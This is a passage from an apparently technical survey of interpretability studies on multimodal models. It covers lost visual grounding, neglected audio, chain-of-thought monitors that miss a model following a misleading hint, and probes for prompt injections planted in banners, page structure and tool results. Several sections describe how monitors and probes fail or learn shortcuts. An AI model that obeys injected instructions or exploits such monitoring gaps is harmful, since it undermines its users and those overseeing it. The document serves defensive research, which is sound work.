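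A sentence like "let me check the image again" in a model's reasoning is not evidence that the model looks again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one image, swapped it for a similar image with a different answer, and added such a sentence to the reasoning. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of questions correctly when it received only the second image, but 34.1% after the swap. When the user asked it to look again in a new turn, accuracy was 85.4%. The model could therefore still use the new image after a long chain of thought, but it usually did not when the sentence about checking was in its own reasoning.

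Shi and colleagues found that the user's request raised attention to the image much more than the model's own phrase did, and they take this as the explanation. But a new user turn changes more than attention, and directly strengthening attention did little in the experiments with false statements.

Fine-tuning was the most effective remedy. Lyu and colleagues trained two models on examples in which a false statement is checked against the image and corrected. They trained a control group of models on the same questions with true statements. The table shows recovery on new questions across all three tasks.

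| Model and false statement | Original | Trained on true statements | Trained on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, plain | 61.1% | 69.6% | 88.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, "Looking at the image" | 43.8% | 63.9% | 87.3% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, plain | 70.3% | 58.8% | 85.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, "Looking at the image" | 54.8% | 57.2% | 82.8% |

The training examples contained only plain statements, so the improvement carried over to a new wording. The control made MiMo worse on plain statements, partly because many of its responses became too long to finish. MiMo's 15-point gain over the original model is therefore more informative than its 26-point gain over the control.

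Accuracy with true statements stayed above 93%, so the models had not simply learned to contradict the first sentence. But they might have learned to ignore it, which would give the right answer whether the sentence was true or false, because the models can answer these questions without it. A stricter test would place false statements later in the reasoning, where the model depends on its earlier steps.

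### Falling attention as a warning signal

The 2026 position paper *Visual Evidence Collapse as the Missing Signal in Adaptive Multimodal Retrieval* (Aslanoğlu) proposes using attention to detect lost visual grounding rather than to correct it. It argues that reasoning VLMs can lose their grounding in the image while their token entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, falls. A monitor that relies on entropy would then register growing confidence. The proposed signal, Visual Attention Trajectory, tracks the decline in attention mass on image tokens as the model writes. A multimodal RAG system could use it to decide when to retrieve more evidence.

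Some decline in the image's share of attention is inevitable, because each new word takes a share, just as retrieved documents do. If a long chain of thought raises the sum of the text's exponentiated attention scores from 80 to 380 while the image's sum stays at 20, the image's share falls from 20% to 5%.

Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, tested how useful attention to the image is as a warning signal. They gave three reasoning VLMs 300 questions from each of three benchmarks and measured this attention at seven points between the first word of reasoning and the last word of the answer. Attention to the image fell in at least 94% of responses for every combination of model and benchmark, and attention to the regions needed for the answer fell by more than half on average. A fall alone therefore cannot separate wrong answers from right ones, and an alarm would have to depend on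 the size or timing of the fall.

A fall in attention to the image also meant different things on different tasks. On HallusionBench, which includes altered images meant to mislead, attention to the image was lower throughout for wrong answers than for right ones. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, it started higher for wrong answers and ended lower. This makes sense if a model can read the numbers early and then calculate without the picture. Once the pump assistant has correctly read 8 bar and a limit of 6, it doesn't need the photo to compare them.

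Raghu and Pandev then added a visual check to a monitor based on entropy. The monitor accepted the 90% of answers it rated safest, and the check replaced whichever accepted answers had the lowest visual attention. They fitted the monitor on one benchmark and tested it on another, in 18 combinations. The check reduced errors among accepted answers in 6 combinations and increased them in 12, by at most about 1.9 points either way. It helped on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level science questions, and hurt on MathVista, so an operator would need to know the type of task in advance. Entropy averaged over the whole response was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, a better result than Aslanoğlu's argument might suggest.

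An attention alarm could catch a model that reads a diagram once and then stops attending to it in a task that requires looking at it repeatedly. It would probably miss most planted falsehoods, because in nine of the 12 comparisons, attention to the image was similar whether the response adopted the falsehood or recovered from it. Those measurements covered only the first 100 tokens, so a difference might appear later.

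### Redirecting attention at the final answer

The method in *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, October 2026) leaves the model's reasoning unchanged and intervenes only when the model writes its answer. Pan, Xu and Shen first examined wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, keeping the reasoning fixed and replacing the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one. Compared with these replacements, the original image raised the probability of the correct option by 0.074 on average and that of the wrong option the model had chosen by only 0.015, but the written reasoning outweighed this effect.

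Their method, TVER, takes attention away from the text tied to the current answer, such as the chosen option and the last step of reasoning. It gives this attention to the quarter of image tokens that seem most specific to the question. If $M$ is the attention on the selected text, the amount moved is

$$m = \min(0.6\,M,\ 0.20)$$

For $M = 0.30$, TVER moves 0.18. For $M = 0.50$, it would move 0.30 but stops at the limit of 0.20.

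TVER raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers and made 1.4% to 3.4% of correct ones wrong, depending on the benchmark. On TreeBench, which tests detailed visual reasoning, it corrected about 57 answers per 1,000 questions and made about 10 wrong. In an ablation, shifting attention to random image tokens raised accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for the tokens TVER selected. This selection may explain why TVER helped when doubling attention to the whole image did not, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

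After the pump assistant writes "The gauge reads 5 bar", TVER might correct its answer if the assistant's hidden states still favour 8 bar when it writes that answer. TVER cannot do so if the model never extracted the reading, the photo is ambiguous, or the mistake is in the calculation. Pan and colleagues list these limits. In their error analysis, the image supported the correct option more than the chosen one in only 61% of cases. TVER also does not flag errors. It changes every answer in the same way, and any tool an agent had already called because of the false sentence would have run before TVER acted.

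### Can a reader tell which source the model used?

Reading the chain of thought is the natural alternative to these methods because it needs no access to hidden states. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) examined how well it works. The researchers first tracked the probability of each answer as 18 VLMs reasoned. Right and wrong responses usually diverged early, and later steps mostly reinforced the answer that was already most probable. This could help explain why a false first sentence does so much damage.

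They then gave misleading hints to four of these models, two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models and two Qwen3-VL reasoning models. Each maths problem appeared entirely in an image, and the prompt added a hint such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." They tested each model only on problems it normally solved, and measured a hint's effect by how much it raised the probability of the hinted answer. Most types of hint clearly shifted the answers, and the professor hint shifted them more than a user's guess did. The weakest hint was a line of debugging output that indirectly revealed an answer.

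Another VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then read the reasoning in two roles. As a hint monitor, it received the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. As a modality monitor, it received no information about a hint and judged whether the reasoning relied on the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues score detection by combining the share of influenced answers a monitor catches with the share of uninfluenced answers it clears. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.25. If the score is the product of the two shares, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

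The hint monitor scored higher than the modality monitor on the reasoning models and lower on the instruction-tuned models. The reasoning models' long chains of thought often mentioned the hint, but they also contained so much detail from the diagram that the answer looked visually grounded. The instruction-tuned models rarely mentioned the hint, but their short reasoning often failed to support the answer. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, found no such option and chose the hinted 90°. The modality monitor correctly flagged this answer as unsupported by the image, but it would presumably have flagged a random guess too.

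In another example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly derived a length of 2√3 from the diagram, then wrote that it should follow the professor, who had said 6. The modality monitor classified the answer as grounded in the image, although under its instructions an answer is not grounded in the image when the model abandons what it observed. The monitor misjudged evidence that was in the text. A stronger monitor may not be enough to fix this, since GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as Qwen on a subset of the tests.

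In practice, nobody knows in advance which hint to look for, so the modality monitor is the more realistic of the two. But even a perfect one would miss hints written into the image, because a model that follows them is relying on the image, though not on the diagram. When Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put the hints in the image instead of the prompt, most had about the same influence.

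## When sound is encoded but does not reach the answer

Suppose the technician sends the pump assistant a video instead of a photo. The gauge looks normal, but a bearing outside the frame is grinding loudly. An audio-visual model's hidden states may well encode the grinding sound. But when sound and picture conflict, such models often describe only what is on screen.

### Swapping the soundtrack

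Sound enters the model much as an image does. A spectrogram shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. An encoder and an adapter turn patches of the spectrogram into audio tokens, which often alternate with video tokens from the same moments.

In most videos the picture suggests the sound, so a correct description doesn't show that the model used the audio. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 250 videos the wrong soundtrack. They took YouTube clips with human descriptions of the sounds and paired each picture with a soundtrack whose description was as different as possible. In one pair, a black bird on a wire opens its beak while a man talks over running water. Another 250 clips kept their original sound.

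Qwen2.5-Omni 3B was prompted to describe what could be seen and heard in each clip, and a language model scored how well each description matched the real sounds. The average score was 60% for the original clips and 23% for the swapped ones.

Applying the logit lens to the audio tokens then produced words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese. According to the paper's abstract, this information is in intermediate layers, but the readable words appeared mainly in the last five layers. The information may exist earlier, since the logit lens finds only what the output layer could already turn into words.

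| Model | Real sounds found in words decoded from audio tokens | Score of the written description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

The two columns are not quite comparable because the first measures only recall, while written descriptions also lose points for invented sounds. Still, the decoded words included the right sound even in cases where the description omitted it.

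### Which layers does the picture act through?

Selvakumar and colleagues used attention knockout to find where the sound gets lost. They blocked attention between the words being generated and the audio or video tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique to Qwen2.5-Omni and Video-SALMONN2 Plus, but with multiple-choice questions about people speaking in ordinary videos. The table shows the main results for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B.

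| Study and task | Blocked attention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selvakumar, describing sound in original clips | Generated words to audio | Score about 10% lower |
| Selvakumar, describing sound in original clips | Generated words to video | Score about 10% lower |
| Selvakumar, describing sound in swapped clips | Generated words to audio, final layers | Score up to about 50% lower |
| Selvakumar, describing sound in swapped clips | Generated words to video, final layers | Score about 50% higher |
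| Suharitdamrong, multiple choice | Question to audio and video, middle layers | Correct answer less likely |
| Suharitdamrong, multiple choice | Last token directly to audio or video | Almost none |
| Suharitdamrong, multiple choice | All text to audio and video, layers 31 to 35 | Accuracy 42.2% → 42.5% |

In the multiple-choice task, information from the clip moves to the question's tokens in the middle layers and then to the last token in late layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues discarded all audio and video tokens after layer 26 with little effect on accuracy. Attention to the video rose sharply at layer 31, but it went to a few uninformative "sink" tokens. The researchers suggest that the late integration in the captioning study may also reflect such sinks.

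Attention sinks are a good reason to distrust attention weights, but they don't easily explain why blocking the video improved descriptions of the sound. Differences between the tasks probably matter more. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which the model can settle before it answers, whereas it may draw on the clip again for each word of a description. The multiple-choice clips also had their own soundtracks, so the picture was less likely to conflict with the sound. Suharitdamrong and colleagues leave mismatched clips to future work.

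The 50% improvement is also hard to interpret, because blocking the video raises the attention weight on everything else, including the audio. A model that can no longer attend to a dog in the video will also report nonexistent barking less often, which improves its score even if it picks up no more of the real sound.

### When the model does mention the sound

Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, measured what each source contributes to a word. They split the model's score for the word, before the softmax, into a sum:

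$$\ell = C_{\text{video}} + C_{\text{audio}} + C_{\text{prompt}} + C_{\text{earlier words}} + C_{\text{other}}$$

Each of the first four terms measures how much the information attention copied from those positions contributed. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, with swapped soundtracks, words for the event on screen received 8.32 from video and 0.19 from audio on average. Words for the event in the soundtrack received 0.00 from video and 5.90 from audio. So when the model does name a sound that conflicts with the picture, the name comes mainly from the audio positions.

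Models vary in how often they mention the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned it in 28 of 50 captions, Ola-7B in 27 of 46, and video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B in only 3 of 50. This task may have been easier than Selvakumar and colleagues' version because the prompt explicitly asked for both the scene and its sounds, and each clip contained a single kind of event. *C$^3$PO* (2026) attributes 86% to 95% of failures in ten models to relying on one modality and ignoring the others. The dominant modality depended on the type of task and was not always vision.

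Cascone and colleagues also found that removing the sound can give a misleading result. When they replaced the audio in ordinary clips with silence, the audio's contribution to the score for words naming a sound's source fell by 0.66 in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, while the video's rose by 0.69, so the total barely changed. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the audio had contributed nothing. But dividing the score between audio and video has the same limit as Cheng and colleagues' method, since a video token may already contain information from neighbouring audio tokens.

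### Is training the cause?

Developers often build audio-visual models from vision-language models, or train them largely on the same kind of data. To test whether this explains the bias, Selvakumar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the audio. They then gave its vision-language base model, Qwen2.5-VL, the same picture and the words Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far, but no audio, and compared the two models' predictions for each next word.

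Of the words Qwen2.5-Omni used about sounds, 66% were also Qwen2.5-VL's top prediction and 85% were among its top three. The figures for InternOmni, which is built directly on the vision-language model InternVL, were 71% and 90%. One clip showed a helicopter over a city, while the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni described a clear helicopter sound, in words that Qwen2.5-VL would also have predicted. Qwen2.5-VL did not rank the words about the child highly.

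However, the 85% figure does not measure the share of words that came from the picture. Half of the clips had their original soundtrack, so the sound of a helicopter could be correctly inferred from a picture of one. The base model could also guess the next word from the words already written. Selvakumar and colleagues say only that training could explain the bias.

Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, provide better evidence because they changed the training. They take two clips with different answers to the same question and test all four combinations of the clips' pictures and sounds. The table gives invented values of ln p(yes) − ln p(no) for the question "Is there a cello sound?"

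| | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello in the picture | 3 | 1 |
| Trumpet in the picture | −1 | −3 |

This model answers "yes" whenever the picture shows a cello. Changing the sound moves the value by 2, and changing the picture moves it by 4. The picture's share of the total effect is therefore 4/(4 + 2), or about 0.67, when it should be zero.

In models based on Qwen2.5-Omni and in MiniCPM-o 2.6, the picture's share was about one half, and further training by the usual methods did not reduce it. Ma and Lin then trained a model on all four combinations, labelling each by its sound. On new questions, the picture's share fell by 59.9%, and the proportion of conflicting clips in which the answer followed the sound rose by 13.7 percentage points. Ordinary training data rarely contains such conflicts, so a model can get the right answer from the picture without learning to use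 the sound.

### The same evidence as sound or as an image

Omni models, which accept text, images and audio, can give different answers when the same evidence arrives as a sound or as an image. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, gave three such models matched audio and image versions of multiple-choice items. The two answers differed on 23% to 70% of items, depending on the model and task.

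Cho and Park first trained a probe to predict which letter the model would choose from its hidden state $h$ at the answer position. The probe's weights define three directions, which they call the Answer Subspace. If the columns of $Q$ hold these directions, the rest of the hidden state is

$$r = (I - QQ^\top)h$$

For example, if $h$ were (2, 5, 1) and the only answer direction were the first axis, $r$ would be (0, 5, 1). A second probe was trained on the remainders from the audio and image runs to predict whether the two answers would differ. Its two most important directions alone predicted disagreement with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5.

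They then shifted the hidden state along each set of directions, at about three-quarters of the model's depth, by up to 40 times the usual spread.

| Directions shifted | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Answer Subspace | 83% to 100% |
| Directions that predict disagreement | 0% to 5% |
| Random directions | 0.5% to 9% |

The result in the first row is expected, since the researchers chose those directions for their ability to predict the answer. The directions that predict disagreement had no more effect than random ones, which is more informative. Cho and Park acknowledge that the disagreement directions may partly reflect how difficult or ambiguous an item is.

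Another test used items on which both versions had led to the same answer. Shifting the Answer Subspace in only one run made the answers differ in 77% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 25% when both runs received the same shift. This shows that misaligned answer states can produce disagreement, but not that ordinary disagreements arise this way. Shifts of up to five times the usual spread caused no more disagreement when applied to one run than when applied to both.

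The disagreement probe would also make a poor alarm because it needs hidden states from both runs, and by then the system could compare the two answers directly.

### What a probe for sound can confirm

If the pump assistant reports that the pump is fine, a probe for the grinding bearing may still show that the model encoded the noise, even though the noise had no effect on the answer. A log entry stating "sound detected" would then falsely reassure the operator.

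*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when questions about 500 film clips contained a false detail. For example, one question mentions a delicate string melody and asks what a man says next, and its misleading version replaces the melody with a loud drumbeat. The models could choose an option stating that the audio detail was wrong. Seven of eight open-weight models chose it for at most 6.6% of misleading audio questions, and four never chose it. Yet in six of those seven, linear probes distinguished misleading from accurate audio questions with 76% to 79% accuracy.

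The probes' success is weaker evidence than it seems. A classifier given only the words of the question reached 71.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the information that text could predict, the probes' accuracy fell to between 66% and 70%. Always choosing "accurate" would be right 67% of the time, because there were two accurate questions for every misleading one. The evidence is stronger for false visual details, where the probes' accuracy was 77% to 81% after the same correction.

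Nguyen and colleagues also used a probe to raise the scores of options that reject a false detail. The mean of the accuracies on normal and misleading questions rose by 15 points, or by 9.9 points when they limited the drop in accuracy on normal questions to 3 points. In most models, the method worked by making rejection more likely in general. The result shows that an added component can use the signal, but it doesn't show that the model uses it unaided.

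A monitor for the pump could flag a grinding noise that the probe detects but the assistant's answer leaves out. But many sounds are irrelevant, and an answer can mention a noise without acting on it. As with the gauge needle, the only way to show whether the decision depended on the grinding is to replace it with a normal hum and see whether the decision changes.

### Retrieved recordings and agents

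Researchers have hardly tested these internal methods on retrieved audio or video, and in the experiments above they supplied the relevant clip themselves. The closest case is a second test by Suharitdamrong and colleagues, in which the model had to choose which of four images matched a sound, or which of four sounds matched an image. Information from the four candidates reached the answer both through the item to be matched and through the option letters. A monitor designed for a single video could therefore read the wrong tokens when a search returns several recordings.

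*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) examines how models find a spoken or displayed fact within a longer recording. Mostly the same attention heads were involved in both cases, and disabling the top 5% disrupted the search. The whole recording was already in the model's input, so the paper did not test retrieval from an external collection.

In *LEAP* (2026), a system selects passages from long videos before answering. Silencing the audio during selection changed which passages it chose, and the selections with and without sound had a median overlap of 0.43. Two sets of ten passages that share six would have this overlap, because six of their 14 distinct passages appear in both. Sound can therefore affect the answer before the answering model receives any input, and a probe on that model's hidden states would miss this effect.

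A search might also return a recording together with a faulty transcript. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave two audio-language models spoken and written sentences that contradicted each other, for example about whether someone had married two or three times. On questions about numbers, Ultravox, one of the two models, followed the audio only 18% of the time. Disabling the components most important for processing the text raised this to 95%, so the model had still encoded the audio when it answered from the text. A gentler fix, copying late-layer audio states back into earlier layers, raised the average share of answers that followed the audio from 35% to 46% across the tests.

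For agents, the evidence comes from task scores. *Omni-Workspace* (2026) compares agents that receive audio directly with agents that rely on transcripts and other audio-analysis tools. On tasks involving sounds other than speech, the agents that received audio directly scored 62 to 63, and those that relied on tools scored 48 to 53. A transcript of the technician's video might omit the grinding, and then no probe on the agent's hidden states could recover it.

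## Probes for prompt injection in agents that read screens

Suppose the pump assistant now works in a browser, where it looks at a screenshot of the plant's control page, clicks a button and looks again. An outsider who can post notices on that page adds a banner with instructions for the assistant. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which material the agent reads contains instructions that did not come from its user. The misuse probes described earlier look for harmful requests from users, but this user has made no harmful request.

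Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. A slower second check can then examine whatever a probe flags, as in the cascades described earlier.

An injection probe might detect any of three things: exposure, malicious content, or a successful attack. Exposure means only that the attacker's text is present, so a probe can detect it from any trace of that text, such as an unusually long page. To detect malicious content, the probe has to respond to the instructions in the text and not to a harmless notice in the same place. To detect a successful attack, it has to predict whether the agent will follow those instructions. Most studies label their examples by exposure, and a high score on those labels does not show that the probe can detect malicious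 content or successful attacks.

### A banner, a page label and a tool result

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tests probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 80 recorded tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks. Each task has between 3 and 24 steps, and the researchers planted an injection at one step of each task. They trained the probes on 48 tasks, validated them on 12 and tested them on 20.

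An injection can appear in three places, and Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each. It can be a visible banner in the screenshot, which reaches the model as image tokens. It can be in the page structure, a text description of the page's buttons, links and labels, where a person looking at the screen may not see it. Or it can be in a tool result, the text that a tool returns to the agent.

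They recorded hidden states at six depths and summarised each in five ways, three based on image tokens and two on text tokens. Each summary has 3,584 numbers, so each step yields 107,520, which a logistic regression uses to predict whether the step contains an injection. They also fitted a logistic regression to only four facts about each step: the step number, task length, prompt length, and the difference in prompt length from the same step without an injection.

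| Place of the injection | Probe's AUC (95% interval) | Clean steps flagged when the probe catches 95% of injections | AUC from four simple facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 0.998 (0.991–1.000) | 0.5% | 0.614 |
| Page structure | 0.705 (0.600–0.818) | 75% | 1.000 |
| Tool result | 0.771 (0.630–0.902) | 84% | 1.000 |

The screenshot probe had only 48 injected steps to learn from, but it learned something that carries over to new pages. When Li and colleagues shuffled the training labels, a new probe had enough numbers to memorise them perfectly, but it scored 0.492 on the test tasks. The original probe also scored 0.992 on average when they held out one combination of banner text and position at a time.

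### Changing only the text in the banner

To find out what the screenshot probe had learned, Li and colleagues drew three other banners on the same screenshots at the same steps. The banners had the same position and colour as the injection and differed only in their contents. One contained meaningless text made by scrambling the injection's characters, another a harmless instruction such as a tip about using the page, and the third no text. They did not retrain the probe.

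| Banner | AUC against clean pages | AUC of the injection against this banner (95% interval) | Pages where the injection scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0.998 | – | – |
| Meaningless text | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327–0.647) | 11 of 20 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585–0.867) | 18 of 20 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970–1.000) | 20 of 20 |

The probe separates meaningless text from clean pages exactly as well as it separates injections from clean pages, but it does no better than chance at telling injections from meaningless text. It ranks injections far above a coloured box without text, so it seems to respond to text in this kind of banner rather than to the box alone.

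The probe usually scored the harmless instructions lower than the injection on the same page, which may partly reflect their meaning. Typography could also explain the difference, because the meaningless text kept the injection's capitals and punctuation and the harmless instructions did not. There were only five harmless instructions, and half of the banners showing them scored at least 0.998 out of 1, so a monitor that caught most of the injections would also flag many of these banners.

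In an earlier control, Li and colleagues tested the probe on ordinary harmless banners, such as a sale or a cookie notice, and the probe barely distinguished them from clean pages (AUC 0.537). These banners differed from the injections in colour, length and style. When the harmless text matched the injections in these respects, the AUC rose to 0.993. The earlier control alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the probe ignores harmless banners.

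The position of the tokens may also have limited what the probe could detect. Three of its five summaries come from image tokens, and a fourth comes from the first text token after the image. If the user's task follows the screenshot in the prompt, these four summaries cannot reflect it because they come from earlier tokens. An instruction to open the settings page is an injection only if the user did not ask for it, so a probe that cannot use the task can at best learn what injections tend to look like.

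### Why four simple facts reach 1.000

The perfect scores for text injections follow from how Li and colleagues built the data. Every injected step has a clean version that is identical except for the added text. Suppose two clean prompts are 600 and 900 tokens long, and an injection adds 15 tokens to each, making them 615 and 915. No threshold on length separates the injected prompts from the clean ones, because the clean prompt of 900 tokens is longer than the injected one of 615. But the change in length from the clean version is 15 for both injected prompts and 0 for both clean ones, so any threshold between 0 and 15 separates them. A banner in the screenshot adds almost no tokens, which is why the same length information reaches only 0.614 there.

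This baseline gets a perfect score without using the meaning of the added text, so even a perfect score from the probe would not have shown that it detects malicious instructions. The result does not prove that the probe relied on length. The probe reads one run at a time, so it cannot calculate the change in length, and it scored far below 1.000. The baseline could never work as a monitor, because a live system has no clean copy of the page to compare with.

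In a second and more informative test of the text probes, Li and colleagues added harmless text of roughly the same length as the injections. The probes ranked the injection above the harmless text only 36% of the time for both page structure and tool results, which is worse than guessing. The harmless text scored higher in 70% of the tasks for page structure and in 85% for tool results. The lengths did not match exactly, but a probe that responded to malicious content should have done better.

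The probes also found no signal common to text and images. A probe trained on both kinds of text injection scored 0.512 on banners in screenshots, with an interval from 0.399 to 0.618. If it had detected malicious instructions in general, it should have detected them in images too. But the text probes were poor to begin with, so this failure is only weak evidence that Qwen2.5-VL lacks a general representation of malicious instructions.

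These results support the claim that a probe can tell this model's hidden states with these banners from those without them. They don't show that the probe detects malicious content, but 20 test tasks are too few to prove that it ignores content. The interval for telling meaningless text from an injection reaches 0.647, which would be a modest ability to separate the two. Li and colleagues added the matched banners after seeing the score of 0.998, and they treat their interpretation as exploratory. A probe also separated pages with banners from clean pages on a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but they did not repeat the controls on it.

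The labels also don't show whether an injection succeeded. The researchers replayed recorded tasks, giving the model the correct earlier actions and the original screenshot at each step, regardless of what it had just proposed. An injection therefore could not lead it to a different page. The study also could not determine whether stopping the agent at flagged steps would help, because only 0.5% of the model's outputs met the benchmark's strict format for an action. In a small test on 11 tasks, Li and colleagues put the model's own earlier actions in the prompt, and the banner probe still scored 1.000. However, the screenshots in that test also came from the recording.

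### Exposure in text agents

Studies of text agents have much more data than studies of agents that read screens, and their agents act freely in a simulated environment instead of following a recording. Most of these text-agent studies use AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, an office, a Slack workspace and a travel service, and includes ordinary user tasks and planted injections.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on eight open-weight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Each probe reads the hidden state just before the agent starts its reply and predicts whether the latest tool result contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it. They trained the probes on eight combinations of application, attack type and system prompt, and tested them on 16 combinations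 in which all three were new. The AUC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the layer that did best on the test data.

Dong and colleagues also respond to the warning from Li and colleagues. When trained on little data, their probe for Qwen3-8B did much better on its training cases than on new ones, which suggests that it had learned features specific to the training set. The gap narrowed with more training data, which they take as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts.

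They then had the system respond when the probe's score exceeds 0.5 by starting the agent's reasoning with a short reminder to watch for injected instructions, and repeating this for the next three turns. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No defence | Reminder in every tool result | Caution at every turn | Caution when the probe fires |
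|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 65.6 | 18.2 / 68.0 | 3.6 / 54.3 | 2.9 / 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 / 50.7 | 8.5 / 47.9 | 2.3 / 29.2 | 3.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 / 93.8 | 7.6 / 90.7 | 2.7 / 82.6 | 3.0 / 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 / 92.4 | 0.1 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 89.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0 / 70.6 | 15.0 / 66.3 | 7.0 / 56.0 | 7.0 / 66.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 / 91.4 | 0.0 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 91.1 | 0.0 / 91.8 |

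The caution itself prevents most of the attacks, and applying it at every turn works about as well as applying it only when the probe fires. The probe reduces how much the caution interferes with ordinary tasks. In Qwen3-8B, constant caution cut task completion to 54.3%, while caution triggered by the probe left it at 69.1%. In the two largest Qwen3.5 and Gemma models, a plain reminder in every tool result did nearly as well without a probe.

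However, a probe's signal can be useful without being a signal of malicious content. Dong and colleagues asked each model about 128 possible descriptions of its situation and compared its answers with the probe's scores. The description "Prompt-injection risk is present" ranked between 3rd and 87th in how well it matched the scores, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, which is also true of many harmless tool outputs.

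### Probes that learn the conversation

Comparing training and test scores reveals a shortcut only if it works in training and fails in the test. Kale and Vishwanath searched six open models on AgentDojo for shortcuts that work in both, with about 23,000 runs per model.

In the usual test, a probe must distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked runs. If the poisoned email is usually the second thing the agent reads, a probe can score well by recognising the second step. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. A live system could calculate all seven, unlike the change in length used by Li and colleagues. The classifier had no access to the model, but it reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that appeared in training and 0.91 to 0.96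 in new ones. Standard probes on hidden states reached 0.97 to 1.00.

They then compared each attack with three other versions of the same moment. The "clean twin" comes from a run without the injection. The "look-alike" has the injection's formatting around a harmless notice. The third replaces the injection with a harmless instruction meant for a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Against clean twins, the seven numbers scored only 0.65 to 0.75. Standard probes had a median AUC of 0.87 in familiar applications, so they had learned something about the injections, but they also flagged most of the harmless cases.

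The remedy was to include clean twins and look-alikes in the training data. The table shows medians over the six models, with an alarm threshold of 0.5.

| Measure | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
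| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Matched training greatly reduced false alarms everywhere, but in new applications it made the probe miss 42% of attacks that lacked the usual formatting. Some of the improvement came from fitting the classifier differently. When trained on the standard data, the new classifier flagged 59% of clean twins in familiar applications, and the matched data lowered that to 17%.

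False alarms matter because each one triggers a second check. If 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check in familiar applications, compared with 74,000 for the matched probe. At one second per check, that is 88 hours of checking for the standard probe and 21 for the matched probe. In new applications, the standard probe, which Kale and Vishwanath built with the method of Dong and colleagues, flagged between 16% and 34% of normal tool outputs at a threshold of 0.5. The same threshold triggers the caution reminders, so many of them may have appeared when nothing was wrong. This did little harm, since a needless reminder is much less disruptive than a blocked action.

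The comparison changes under a stricter threshold, which operators can set without any attack examples by choosing the value that flags 1% of normal tool outputs. When Kale and Vishwanath set it on the training applications, the matched probe caught 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications and the standard probe caught 79%, though the new classifier caught 91% even with the standard data. In new applications, the matched probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%. But when they set the threshold on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% and the matched probe 74%. A threshold this strict is above the scores of most clean twins, which hides much of the shortcut.

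### What helps a probe generalize

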